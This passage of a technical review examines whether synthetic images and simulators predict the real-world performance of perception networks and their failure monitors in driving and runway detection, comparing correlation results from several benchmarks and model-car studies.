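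A benchmark from April 2026 compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images, altered by three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Detectors based on distance in feature space performed best overall and were the most consistent, followed closely by those based on density scores. Reconstruction-based detectors, the family that includes SelfOracle, were less stable, as were detectors based on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

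The distance score also did well on corrupted and adversarial digits, and this result is useful evidence that its advantage extends to street scenes. But all the shifts were generated. Even where the base images were real, the weather in them was artificial, so the benchmark does not test real rain or fog. Four of the seven alterations are attacks, so if all seven count equally, attacks make up 57% of the score. They would be a far smaller share of the problems most cars encounter. The benchmark also measures how well a monitor detects altered images rather than errors.

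Rankings can even change with the nominal, or familiar, data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes, using 17 collections as the familiar data. Each detector had at least one collection on which it accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Replacing only the vision-language model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 comparisons.

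De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence, level and sharpness. Level is how strongly a picture matches its best class, and sharpness is how far that match stands out from the others. Suppose one picture's match scores for three classes are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and another's are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The second picture matches every class less well, but the gaps are the same, so converting the scores to probabilities gives identical results. The detector MCM uses these probabilities and so loses the level, while MaxLogit uses the best match score directly. On a collection of bird species, where level is the better clue, MCM wrongly accepted 23% of unfamiliar images, compared with 2% for MaxLogit. On ImageNet, where sharpness is more informative, MCM does better.

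Research outside driving has found similar reversals. In *SABRE* (2026), several detectors that worked on ordinary photographs failed on images of body tissue, rating normal tissue as more unusual than real outliers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn to act by trial and error. A density score was best at detecting a stuck actuator, while a different detector was best at detecting delayed observations.

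*OOD-RL-Bench* also found a score that had a high AUROC mainly because of when the anomalies occurred in a run. When the comparison used normal and abnormal moments from the same point in a run, the AUROC was only 0.539. Simulated drives in which fog steadily thickens could produce a similarly misleading AUROC, since a score that rose only with time would be highest in the thickest fog.

One response is to use several monitors together, but this raises the rate of false alarms. Three monitors that each raise an alarm on 5% of normal frames would together do so on about 14% if their false alarms were independent. De la Jara and colleagues avoid this by combining the scores before setting the threshold. They convert an existing detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images, take the lowest of the three, and set one threshold on other familiar images. For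 MCM, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images, so it does not depend on a guess about the field mix.

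## Whether results on synthetic images predict results on real images

Weighting a test correctly does not help if a monitor catches 40% of errors in artificial fog but only 10% in real fog. To see how well synthetic results predict real ones, researchers test many networks on both kinds of image and check whether the same networks do well on both. Most of these studies measure the accuracy of perception networks, and only a few include the scores that monitors use.

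The usual summary is the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the two sets of results lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the results roughly follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability that the synthetic test puts two randomly chosen networks in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 50% for r = 0, 67% for 0.5, 80% for 0.8 and 86% for 0.9, so a correlation that sounds high can still leave a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

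### Early results with photograph classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption and several sets of unaltered photographs. One of those sets, ImageNetV2, is a newer collection made by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's own test images.

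A better classifier tends to do better on every test set, so the team had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Among classifiers with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to this relationship and defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the original images and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones. If ordinary classifiers with 80% on ImageNet typically reach 70% on the new photographs, one that reaches 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

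Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues caution that these figures are based on averages over many effects, and that some individual effects, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors. The result also has limited relevance to a car in fog, because ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in how people selected the photographs, not in weather or camera quality.

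A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether choosing corruptions more carefully would improve the prediction. For each pair of 40 corruptions, they measured how much training a network on one helps it with the other. They used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and lighting changes. They then drew thousands of random suites from the groups and compared how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on each suite with how much they lost on five collections of unaltered images, some of them drawings and artworks.

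Suites of six effects had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural losses when the effects came from two groups, and 0.716 when they came from all six. Suites with three effects from every group averaged 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P. Taking more effects from some groups and fewer from others lowered the correlation, in one series from 0.740 to 0.680. A designer can therefore improve a suite somewhat without any real images by covering dissimilar effects evenly.

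ImageNetV2 was the exception. ImageNet-C predicted accuracy losses there better than the new suites did, with a correlation of 0.857, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for a similar comparison. The likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues did not subtract the effect of clean accuracy. They describe their classifiers as comparable on clean images, but the set ranges from the small ResNet-18 to very large networks trained on extra data. A generally better classifier probably loses less accuracy on both test sets, which alone would produce a high correlation.

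### Common Corruptions and real bad weather

Driving research has since gained a much more relevant set of real images, the Adverse Conditions Dataset (ACDC). It contains labelled photographs of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with scenes similar to those in Cityscapes. Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, measuring the average overlap between predicted and true regions on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 Common Corruptions at severity level 3. The last column applies the formula above to their correlations.

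| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 effects | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

They conclude from the overall figure that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to capture shifted images, because corruptions are a reliable substitute for comparing networks. In a larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the same group repeats the claim that corruptions can stand in for real shifts.

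There is some evidence that results on synthetic images predict results on real images. The correlation is similar for other measures of accuracy, and slightly higher if each network is scored by its worst result over the 15 effects instead of its average. The snow result also shows that a synthetic image can be useful without looking realistic, since Agnihotri and colleagues note that their artificial snow looks different from real snow to people.

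But the conclusion goes too far, and their own results for fog are the best evidence against it. An engineer who tested only on artificial fog would order two networks correctly about 61% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. Frost predicted real fog better than fog did, which nobody would have guessed without real photographs of fog to compare against. (The night result is less damaging. The brightness effect makes images lighter, so it was never an imitation of night.)

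The sample is also small. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features) for Cityscapes. With 26 independent networks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of the networks are variants of the same few designs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Agnihotri and colleagues also don't report how well accuracy on clean Cityscapes images predicts accuracy on ACDC. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the corruptions contributed anything to the 0.759.

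### Weather from an image generator

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues compared results on synthetic and real images, using weather from an image generator instead of fixed effects. They added ControlNet, a second network that makes the generator follow a given layout, to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained ControlNet on Cityscapes photographs with their label maps (which give the class of every pixel) and automatic captions, so it learned to turn a map of road, cars and buildings into a plausible street scene.

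The generator drew a new scene for each foggy test image, using a label map from the Cityscapes validation set and the original photograph's caption with "in fog" added. The label map served as the correct answer for the new image. Each image took about four seconds to generate on an ordinary graphics card, and roughly 500 images were enough for stable results. The method used no photographs of real fog, so an engineer could also use it for conditions that have no real dataset, such as a flooded street.

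The old labels are valid only if the generator follows the layout, and snow may cover the kerb that the label map shows. Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that ACDC's annotators also used clear-weather images to see what the snow covered.

They tested 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images, on ACDC and on IDD, the Indian road dataset. They also tried SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. These are the correlations between overlap scores on generated and real images:

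| Real images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Indian roads | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The results are good overall, but an average over classes can hide poor predictions for the class that matters. For the default generator in fog, the correlation was 0.83 for trucks, 0.54 for the road surface and 0.03 for walls. A network for the lane-keeping car depends mostly on the road, so the road-surface correlation is the most relevant one for it.

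### Clean images as the baseline

Clean validation images are the baseline that any synthetic test has to beat, because the engineers already have them, with labels. If accuracy in clear weather predicts accuracy in real fog better than accuracy in artificial fog does, then creating the artificial fog was wasted effort. For real fog, Loiseau and colleagues give the following correlations:

| Test images | Correlation with real fog | Pairs in the right order |
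|---|---|---|
| Common Corruptions | 0.70 | 75% |
| Generated, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Clean Cityscapes | 0.78 | 78% |
| Physics-based fog | 0.82 | 81% |
| Generated, SDXL | 0.89 | 85% |

The standard corruptions did worse than clean images, while the physics-based fog of Sakaridis and colleagues did slightly better, perhaps because it accounts for distance and the standard fog does not.

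A synthetic test can also beat the baseline without adding much to it. If c stands for results on clean images, s for results on synthetic ones and f for results in real fog, the correlation between s and f that remains after removing what c explains is

(r_sf − r_cf·r_cs) / √((1 − r_cf²)(1 − r_cs²))

This partial correlation depends on how strongly clean and synthetic results are correlated. If that correlation were 0.90, the partial correlation would be about zero for Common Corruptions fog and about 0.69 for SDXL fog. An engineer who already knew the clean results would then learn almost nothing more about real fog from the corruptions, but a good deal from the SDXL images. Effective robustness similarly removes what clean accuracy predicts.

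Accuracy on clean images is a much weaker predictor of results on real images when conditions change more. At night, its correlation with those results was below 0.43, compared with 0.85 for accuracy on the generated images. Synthetic tests are therefore most useful for conditions far from the training data.

It is hard to know in advance which synthetic test to trust. SDXL was much better than the smaller generator for fog and Indian roads but slightly worse for snow and night, and Loiseau and colleagues could tell only because they had real images for comparison. Visual similarity to real images isn't a reliable guide either. Fog from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the closest to real fog by Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, with a score of 163. Physics-based fog scored 183, barely closer than clean images at 185, yet it predicted the networks'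 results better than the Stable Diffusion 1.5 fog did. The measure also responds to differences in street layout, which may explain part of this mismatch.

Recent corruption suites check realism without establishing whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the middle 80% of values in real weather photographs. The paper states that this does not test whether rankings carry over to real weather. *AegisBench* (2026), which covers search and rescue from the air, checks that each step in severity changes a measurable property of the image in the expected direction, but it does not claim that any severity level matches a real event.

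### Why the two fog results differ

Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.349 between Common Corruptions fog and real fog. Loiseau and colleagues found 0.70, even though both teams used Cityscapes-trained networks and ACDC.

Chance may account for much of the difference between the two studies' correlations. With 26 networks in one study and 40 in the other, the difference is a little under two standard errors, even if every network is treated as independent. One unusual network can also shift a correlation based on so few points. Agnihotri and colleagues mention a small version of DeepLabV3+ as an exception to the general trend in their corruption results.

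The choice of networks probably also affects the correlation. Loiseau and colleagues included several small, fast networks, such as MobileNetV3 and BiSeNet, alongside strong modern ones, while Agnihotri and colleagues had a larger share of recent, powerful designs. A wider range of quality raises the correlation even if the synthetic test is no more accurate. Suppose each network's real score equals its synthetic score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the synthetic scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation r is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. If their standard deviation is only 3 points, r drops to 0.51.

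Engineers usually have to choose between networks of similar strength, and a synthetic test is less reliable for that choice than a correlation over 40 mixed networks suggests. The two teams may also have used different severity levels or image sizes, which could have changed the fog enough to affect the result.

### Generated outliers and two anomaly scores

Loiseau and colleagues also studied outlier objects, and here they measured scores that a monitor could use. Their program picks a random square in the lower three-quarters of a Cityscapes image, with sides between a quarter and half the length of the image's shorter side. It enlarges the square and some of its surroundings, and Stable Diffusion draws an object inside the square, using the surroundings as context. The program then shrinks the result and puts it back into the image. To hide the edges of the square, it adds noise to the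 area and uses Stable Diffusion to remove it. Grounded Segment Anything then outlines the object to produce the mask.

With 42 kinds of object, including armchairs, bathtubs and zebras, this gave 23,040 images. People then selected 656 of the most realistic ones.

The 40 segmentation networks have no built-in monitor, so Loiseau and colleagues calculated two scores from the networks' outputs, entropy and MaxLogit (the highest raw class score). They compared results on the generated objects with results on real objects from RoadAnomaly21, part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.

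The networks' entropy on generated objects had a correlation of 0.94 with their entropy on real objects, for both the selected images and the full set. A network that is unsure about a generated zebra is usually also unsure about a real outlier. But this correlation only covers the objects' pixels, and a monitor also has to avoid false alarms on the rest of the image. Measures that include false alarms, such as AUROC and FPR95, had correlations of about 0.8 on the selected images and lower on the full set, so spending an hour or two sorting images by hand may well be worthwhile.

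The generator also inserted cars, which are familiar to the networks. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars and very differently than to generated outliers. This suggests that the generator's traces alone do not explain the high correlations.

However, the correlations describe differences between networks, because each comparison covers 40 segmentation networks that all use the same scoring rule. The team repeated the comparison for a second rule, but two rules are too few to show whether generated objects would help an engineer choose between entropy, MaxLogit, an autoencoder and a feature distance for a network already in the car.

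### Correlations that include the monitor

The BRAVO Challenge, a 2024 competition for segmentation networks, comes closer to testing monitors. Entrants submitted a class and a confidence value for every pixel, and could change both the network and the way it computed confidence. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports results from nearly 100 submissions. The real images came from ACDC and SegmentMeIfYouCan. The synthetic images were Cityscapes scenes with added raindrops on the lens, lens flare or unfamiliar backgrounds, and the 656 selected images with generated objects.

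For the weather images, the organisers combined six measures into one score. Only one of them is plain accuracy. The other five depend on confidence, including the AUROC for separating correct pixels from wrong ones. The combined score therefore mostly reflects how well an entry's confidence reveals its errors. These are some of the correlations between scores on different image sets:

| Real images | Synthetic raindrops | Synthetic flare | Generated objects |
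|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outlier objects | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Results on images with synthetic changes in appearance predicted results in real bad weather fairly well, which is encouraging for monitor tests. However, they predicted almost nothing about outlier detection. Across the submissions, the combined measure for errors on familiar classes was uncorrelated with the one for outlier detection (−0.05).

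However, a synthetic condition did not have to resemble a real one to predict results in it. Results on synthetic raindrops predicted results in real fog better than in real rain, and results on synthetic flare predicted results in real rain better than those on raindrops did. Similarly, the frost effect in Agnihotri and colleagues' study predicted results in real fog. These tests may mostly measure how good an entry is in general, and clean images might have measured that just as well. The challenge had no set of unaltered Cityscapes images for comparison. Teams also submitted several versions of the same method, so there are fewer independent results than submissions.

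The correlation of 0.69 between generated and real outliers is lower than the roughly 0.8 that Loiseau and colleagues found with the same generated images. One reason is that the organisers' score for the generated set also includes errors on familiar classes, while the score for the real set covers only outliers. A team from Eindhoven University of Technology submitted seven related networks, and the one with the best result on real outliers came sixth on the generated set. That network was weak on familiar classes, but it was the best of the seven at detecting outliers when the team averaged the outlier measures over both sets, so the generated objects probably did not cause its lower rank.

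That network also shows that accuracy results can be misleading evidence about monitors. The Eindhoven team attached two different decoders, which turn features into class labels, to the same large backbone. The average overlap with the true regions was almost the same, at 77.6% and 78.2%. But a threshold that accepted 95% of correct pixels also accepted 38% of wrong pixels with the first decoder and 64% with the second.

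An engineer who has already chosen a network needs a comparison in which only the monitor changes. For outliers, the results of Blum and colleagues and of Yan and Elger come close to this. In those results, the ranking of monitors on images with pasted objects only partly predicted their ranking on images with real ones. For real fog, rain and darkness, comparisons of many monitors on one fixed network still seem to be missing.

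### A correct ranking with wrong numbers

Correlation does not measure differences in level or scale. For example, five monitors might miss 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of errors in artificial fog, and 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but the synthetic test underestimates the miss rate by 25 percentage points on average. If the safety requirement is a miss rate of at most 10%, two of the monitors pass the synthetic test, but none meets the requirement in real fog.

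For this reason, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) measures the two properties separately. It treats ranking models in the correct order as the minimum for a synthetic benchmark, and uses mean absolute error to measure how far the scores themselves are off.

An engineer with both synthetic and real results for several monitors could fit a line to them and use it to predict a new monitor's real miss rate from its synthetic one. If the correlation is 0.8 and real miss rates vary between monitors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prediction would still typically be off by about 6 points, because the remaining spread is √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the original. Fitting the line also requires real failures, which the synthetic test was supposed to replace.

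A threshold set on generated objects has the same problem. The correlation of 0.94 for entropy can hold even if real objects produce consistently lower entropy than generated ones. In that case, a threshold that catches 95% of generated objects will miss many real ones.

Loiseau and colleagues' work on calibration comes closest to testing absolute values. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is 90% confident on average but right 60% of the time has an error of about 30 points. They used generated images to adjust each network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On real images, this reduced the calibration error for at least 90% of the networks in each of the four ACDC conditions and for 72.5% on Indian roads.

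Synthetic images can thus move confidence values in the right direction. Adjustment on real images still worked better, even though the method for generated images had the advantage of a separate constant for each class. The reduced error may also still be large, and the experiment did not check how many mistakes a fixed threshold would miss.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how well four vision-language systems found debris on roads in 200 synthetic and 76 real drone images. The synthetic images were made by using an image generator to add debris to real aerial views, and people checked and labelled the results. All four systems had lower F1 scores on the synthetic images, but they ranked in the same order on both sets. The best system remained the best when the researchers repeatedly resampled the images.

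In the other test, four object detectors processed 446 synthetic images from a company's collection and 1,610 real ones from VisDrone, a public drone dataset. This time, all four scored higher on the synthetic images. The best detector on the synthetic images was not the best on the real ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors changed order. The researchers did not calculate confidence intervals, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The synthetic collection depicted scenes such as fires and water rescues and contained too few small objects, which are usually the hardest to detect from the air.

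Zhi and colleagues changed the task, the systems and the generator between the two tests, so the results can't show which change caused the reversals. They do show that absolute scores on synthetic images can be too high or too low, so an engineer can't assume that a synthetic result is a cautious estimate, or that a correction from one task will work for another.

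## The same tests in a simulator and on physical vehicles

Running the same closed-loop test in a simulator and on a physical vehicle measures the sim-to-real gap, which is any difference between the two results. This is a more direct check than comparing accuracy on synthetic and real photographs, which leaves out the steering, the motors and the way one mistake leads to the next. The most detailed comparisons below use model cars, which can fail without endangering anyone.

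### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model car, and a simulated copy of it. The real track was 11 metres long and 52 cm wide. They built the simulated track from a high-resolution photograph of the real one, and gave the simulated camera the same field of view, height and frame rate as the real camera.

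They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that compute the steering angle directly from the image. They trained one version of each network on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and another on 30 hand-driven laps of the real track. The study thus compares separately trained networks of the same design, rather than one network in two settings. Every version could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

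The physical car has no sensor for its position in the lane, so the team trained another network to estimate it from camera images. They made the training data by turning simulated images into realistic ones with CycleGAN, which learns to make one kind of image look like another without matched pairs. Each image kept the exact position recorded by the simulator. On 6,638 real images with known positions, the estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average, about 4% of the road's width.

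In normal driving, the steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between simulator and track, but the positions differed for all three networks. The physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is because real images are noisier and the motors respond with a delay. Measurement may also account for some of the roughness, because the simulated positions are exact and the physical ones are estimates. The 2.3 cm error applies to a car placed by hand and photographed at rest, so the error in motion could be larger.

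Two cars can use the same steering angles equally often but at different points on the track. Someone who had compared only the angles would have overlooked this possibility and concluded that the simulator was accurate.

### Failures under corrupted images

The team then applied 19 corruption effects from Hendrycks and Dietterich, each at five severity levels. A program altered every camera image while the car was driving, so the physical car received real images with artificial fog, blur or noise. The team also tested adversarial attacks by adding a fixed pattern to the images, computed to push the steering to one side. They did 642 one-lap runs in total, which the paper calls simulations, although half took place on the real track.

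The table counts the corruption runs in which the car left the road and could not return, added up over the three networks.

| Corruptions | Runs in each setting | Unrecovered, simulator | Unrecovered, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution and distortion | 45 | 6 | 8 |
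| All | 285 | 152 | 191 |

Corruption failures were more severe on the physical car but only slightly more frequent. There were 197 failures in the simulator and 206 on the track, including runs in which the car left the road and recovered. The main change was a drop in recoveries, from 45 to 15.

Nearly all of the increase in unrecovered failures came from blur and from changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. This may be because a moving camera already blurs its images and real lighting is uneven, so the same added effect destroys more of the remaining detail. The close match for weather is weak evidence that simulated weather tests are accurate, because more than 80% of the weather runs ended off the road in both settings, which left little room for a difference.

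Individual runs can also differ even when the totals are similar. Stocco and colleagues gave each run a severity score based on where the car left the road and whether it recovered. The scores matched in 165 of 285 pairs of simulated and physical runs (58%). The physical run was worse in 76 pairs and the simulated run in 44.

Adversarial attacks, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation, with 32 in 36 simulated runs and 22 in 36 physical ones. No physical run was worse than its simulated counterpart. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated runs and in none on the track. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to the variability and noise of real images, which make a precomputed attack pattern less effective. A simulated test suite with many attacks and few blurs could therefore make the physical car look less reliable than it is, while one with many blurs and no attacks could make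 it look more reliable.

### Uncertainty and the alarm threshold

The study recorded the variance of the steering angles under Monte Carlo dropout, a score that many monitors use, but it did not test a monitor. In normal driving, this variance was higher on the physical car for all three networks. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

An engineer who sets an alarm threshold in the simulator would therefore get more false alarms on the car. By the usual conventions, a negligible difference is below 0.2 standard deviations, a small one is between 0.2 and 0.5, and a large one is at least 0.8. If the uncertainties follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold gives 5% false alarms in the simulator, the rate on the track would be at most about 7% for DAVE-2, between 7% and 13% for Chauffeur, and at least 20% for Epoch. A correction measured on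 one network would not suit the others.

The hardware can add to the problem. The physical car used 16 runs of the network per image to keep up with the camera, while the simulator used 64. If the steering angles follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from 16 runs is typically off by about 37%, compared with 18% for 64 runs. Noisier estimates cross a high threshold more often, even if the true uncertainty is the same.

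A guaranteed limit on false alarms may no longer hold when a monitor moves from a simulator to a vehicle, as with Sinha and colleagues' limit on missed errors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets a false-alarm limit for a robot failure detector, but assumes that calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Sinha and colleagues note that the distribution of runs also depends on the controller, so even a later software update could break this assumption.

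Uncertainty measured in the simulator was still useful for ranking the tests. Stocco and colleagues took 86 configurations that the simulated car had completed successfully and divided them at the median uncertainty of all simulated runs. On the physical car, 21 of the 42 high-uncertainty configurations failed, compared with 4 of the 44 low-uncertainty ones. Testing only the high-uncertainty group would have found 21 of the 25 failures with about half as many physical tests.

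The four missed failures were all among the 21 unrecovered ones. The paper reports a 5% miss rate, or four of all 86 configurations, but an engineer would probably care more that 19% of these severe failures went untested. The stated saving of about 13 hours also looks too high, since 44 five-minute tests take less than four hours. The study does not compare uncertainty with a simpler rule, such as testing the highest corruption levels first. Stronger corruption probably raises both the uncertainty and the risk of failure, so that rule might have worked nearly as well.

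Even so, 25 of the 86 configurations that passed in the simulator failed on the track. These configurations are valuable for testing a monitor because the simulator runs showed no failure for the monitor to detect.

### Disagreement between simulators

Some of the gap may come from the particular simulator rather than from simulation in general. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested this by running the same software in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The software warns a driver about pedestrians ahead. The test scene was deliberately simple, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

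A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as unsafe if the software also failed to detect the pedestrian. The team then repeated every scenario in the other simulator.

Only 78 of the 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. The only conclusion about the software's weaknesses that held in both simulators was that it failed when the car drove at 72 km/h or faster.

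Most of the failures that disappeared in the other simulator did so because of differences in motion. Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that no longer failed, 106 were no longer near misses because the car and the pedestrian did not come close enough. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but the software detected the pedestrian. The search may be part of the reason, because it selects scenarios that barely fail in one simulator, and a small change in timing makes them harmless. That would not explain why so many more failures carried over from one simulator to the other than in the reverse direction.

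The study had no physical runs, so it can't show which simulator was closer to reality. But its results mean that a mismatch between one simulator and one car is weak evidence about simulators in general. Requiring a failure to occur in several simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles* does, would have discarded 151 of the PreScan failures, and some of those might have been real.

The same alarm threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates in different simulators. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) trained detectors on robot movements in the Genesis simulator and tested them in another, MuJoCo. It set the threshold so that 1% of normal cases in Genesis would raise an alarm. In MuJoCo, the false-alarm rate was 1% on flat ground but as high as 7% on rough ground, although the test also used less typical physical settings. The detectors flagged at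 least 96% of abnormal episodes, so the detection rate alone would not have shown the increase in false alarms.

### Whether the images or the motion are to blame

A later Donkey Car study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), separates the effect of simulated images from that of simulated motion by adding two intermediate kinds of test. In one, the physical car moves but its driving software receives simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. A motion-capture system tracks the car so the simulator shows the view from its true position.

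They tested two driving systems. The first was a DAVE-2 network that steered by camera, trained on about 180,000 real images, and the second used a depth sensor to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. These are the numbers of failed runs in the scenes where the tests disagreed:

| System and scene | Simulator | Physical car, simulated sensors | Physical car, mixed reality | Fully physical |
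|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced false failures in the first scene and missed real ones in the other two. Using the physical car's motion with simulated images did not help the camera network, while using real images corrected the result completely. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true obstacle positions, it had no failures in either the simulator or the physical test. In these scenes, the sensor data mattered more than the motion. The samples are small, and repeated runs of the same scene are not independent, but the pattern is consistent.

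Borg and colleagues found the opposite, that motion explained most of the differences. The two results are compatible, because exact timing matters less when a slow model car passes fixed obstacles than when a fast car meets a moving pedestrian.

In the first scene, the camera network was trained only on real images, so every simulated image was unlike its training data. A novelty monitor fitted to the same real images would probably raise an alarm throughout the simulated drive. Retraining the network and the monitor on simulated images, as in *Mind the Gap!*, would avoid this, but the engineers would then be testing a different network and monitor from the ones in the car.

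### Runways in simulated and real images

For landing aircraft, the evidence is mostly about single images, since few researchers can make an aircraft fail on purpose. *LARD* (2023) is a dataset for finding runways during the final approach. Most of its images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite pictures in three dimensions. The paper reports only 103 hand-labelled real images because labelling took so long, though later work reports 1,800.

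*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to about 110,000 images from five sources: three collections of satellite imagery and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The images cover 260 airports, half of them reserved for testing. A common file gives the aircraft's position and attitude, so all five sources can show the same runway from the same place. The team trained detectors on one source, on all five, and on all but one, to measure how much the choice of source matters.

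The matching views would also suit a monitor test. If the novelty score differs between two pictures of the same runway from the same position, the difference must come from how the sources depict the scene. An engineer could compare that difference with the change caused by real fog or darkness. A monitor that reacts more strongly to the renderer than to the fog would be a poor candidate. The dataset has no fog, however, because some of the sources can't show bad weather or night, and the team limited it to good weather to keep the sources comparable.

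Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested detectors on real images from an aircraft's cameras, 200 taken by day and 200 by night at eight airports that were not in the training data. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images and generated 10,000 synthetic ones in X-Plane, half of them night scenes. The average precision here also depends on how closely the predicted box fits the runway.

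| Training images | Average precision, real day | Average precision, real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real daytime images | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| Simulated day and night images | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| Both, with matched features | 67.5% | 43.8% |

The simulated images were evidently realistic enough to improve a detector's performance on real runways at night. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from the simulated night images. Detectors whose simulated training images were all daytime scenes were tested only in daytime, so some of the night-time gain may have come from seeing runways at ten times as many airports.

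Testers also can't tell from these results whether accuracy on simulated night images predicts the 43% on real ones, because Chigot and colleagues report accuracy only on real images. In their example of a failure at night, the detector trained on real daytime images found no runway, which left no box for a monitor to score.

The last row of the table is for CARE, a method that penalises the network when its features for simulated and real runways differ. CARE added little accuracy here, but it might be more useful for a monitor based on distance in feature space, because a threshold set on simulated images would then be more likely to suit real ones. Nobody has shown this for the runway detectors, and the method needs labelled real images.

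### Translating images and rebuilding recorded drives

If unrealistic images cause much of the gap, more realistic ones should reduce it. A network such as CycleGAN can translate simulated images into more realistic ones. This can work for estimating position. In *Mind the Gap!*, a network trained only on translated images located the real car to within a few centimetres. However, that test measured accuracy on single images, and Lambertenghi and colleagues criticise translation methods for being limited to such tests.

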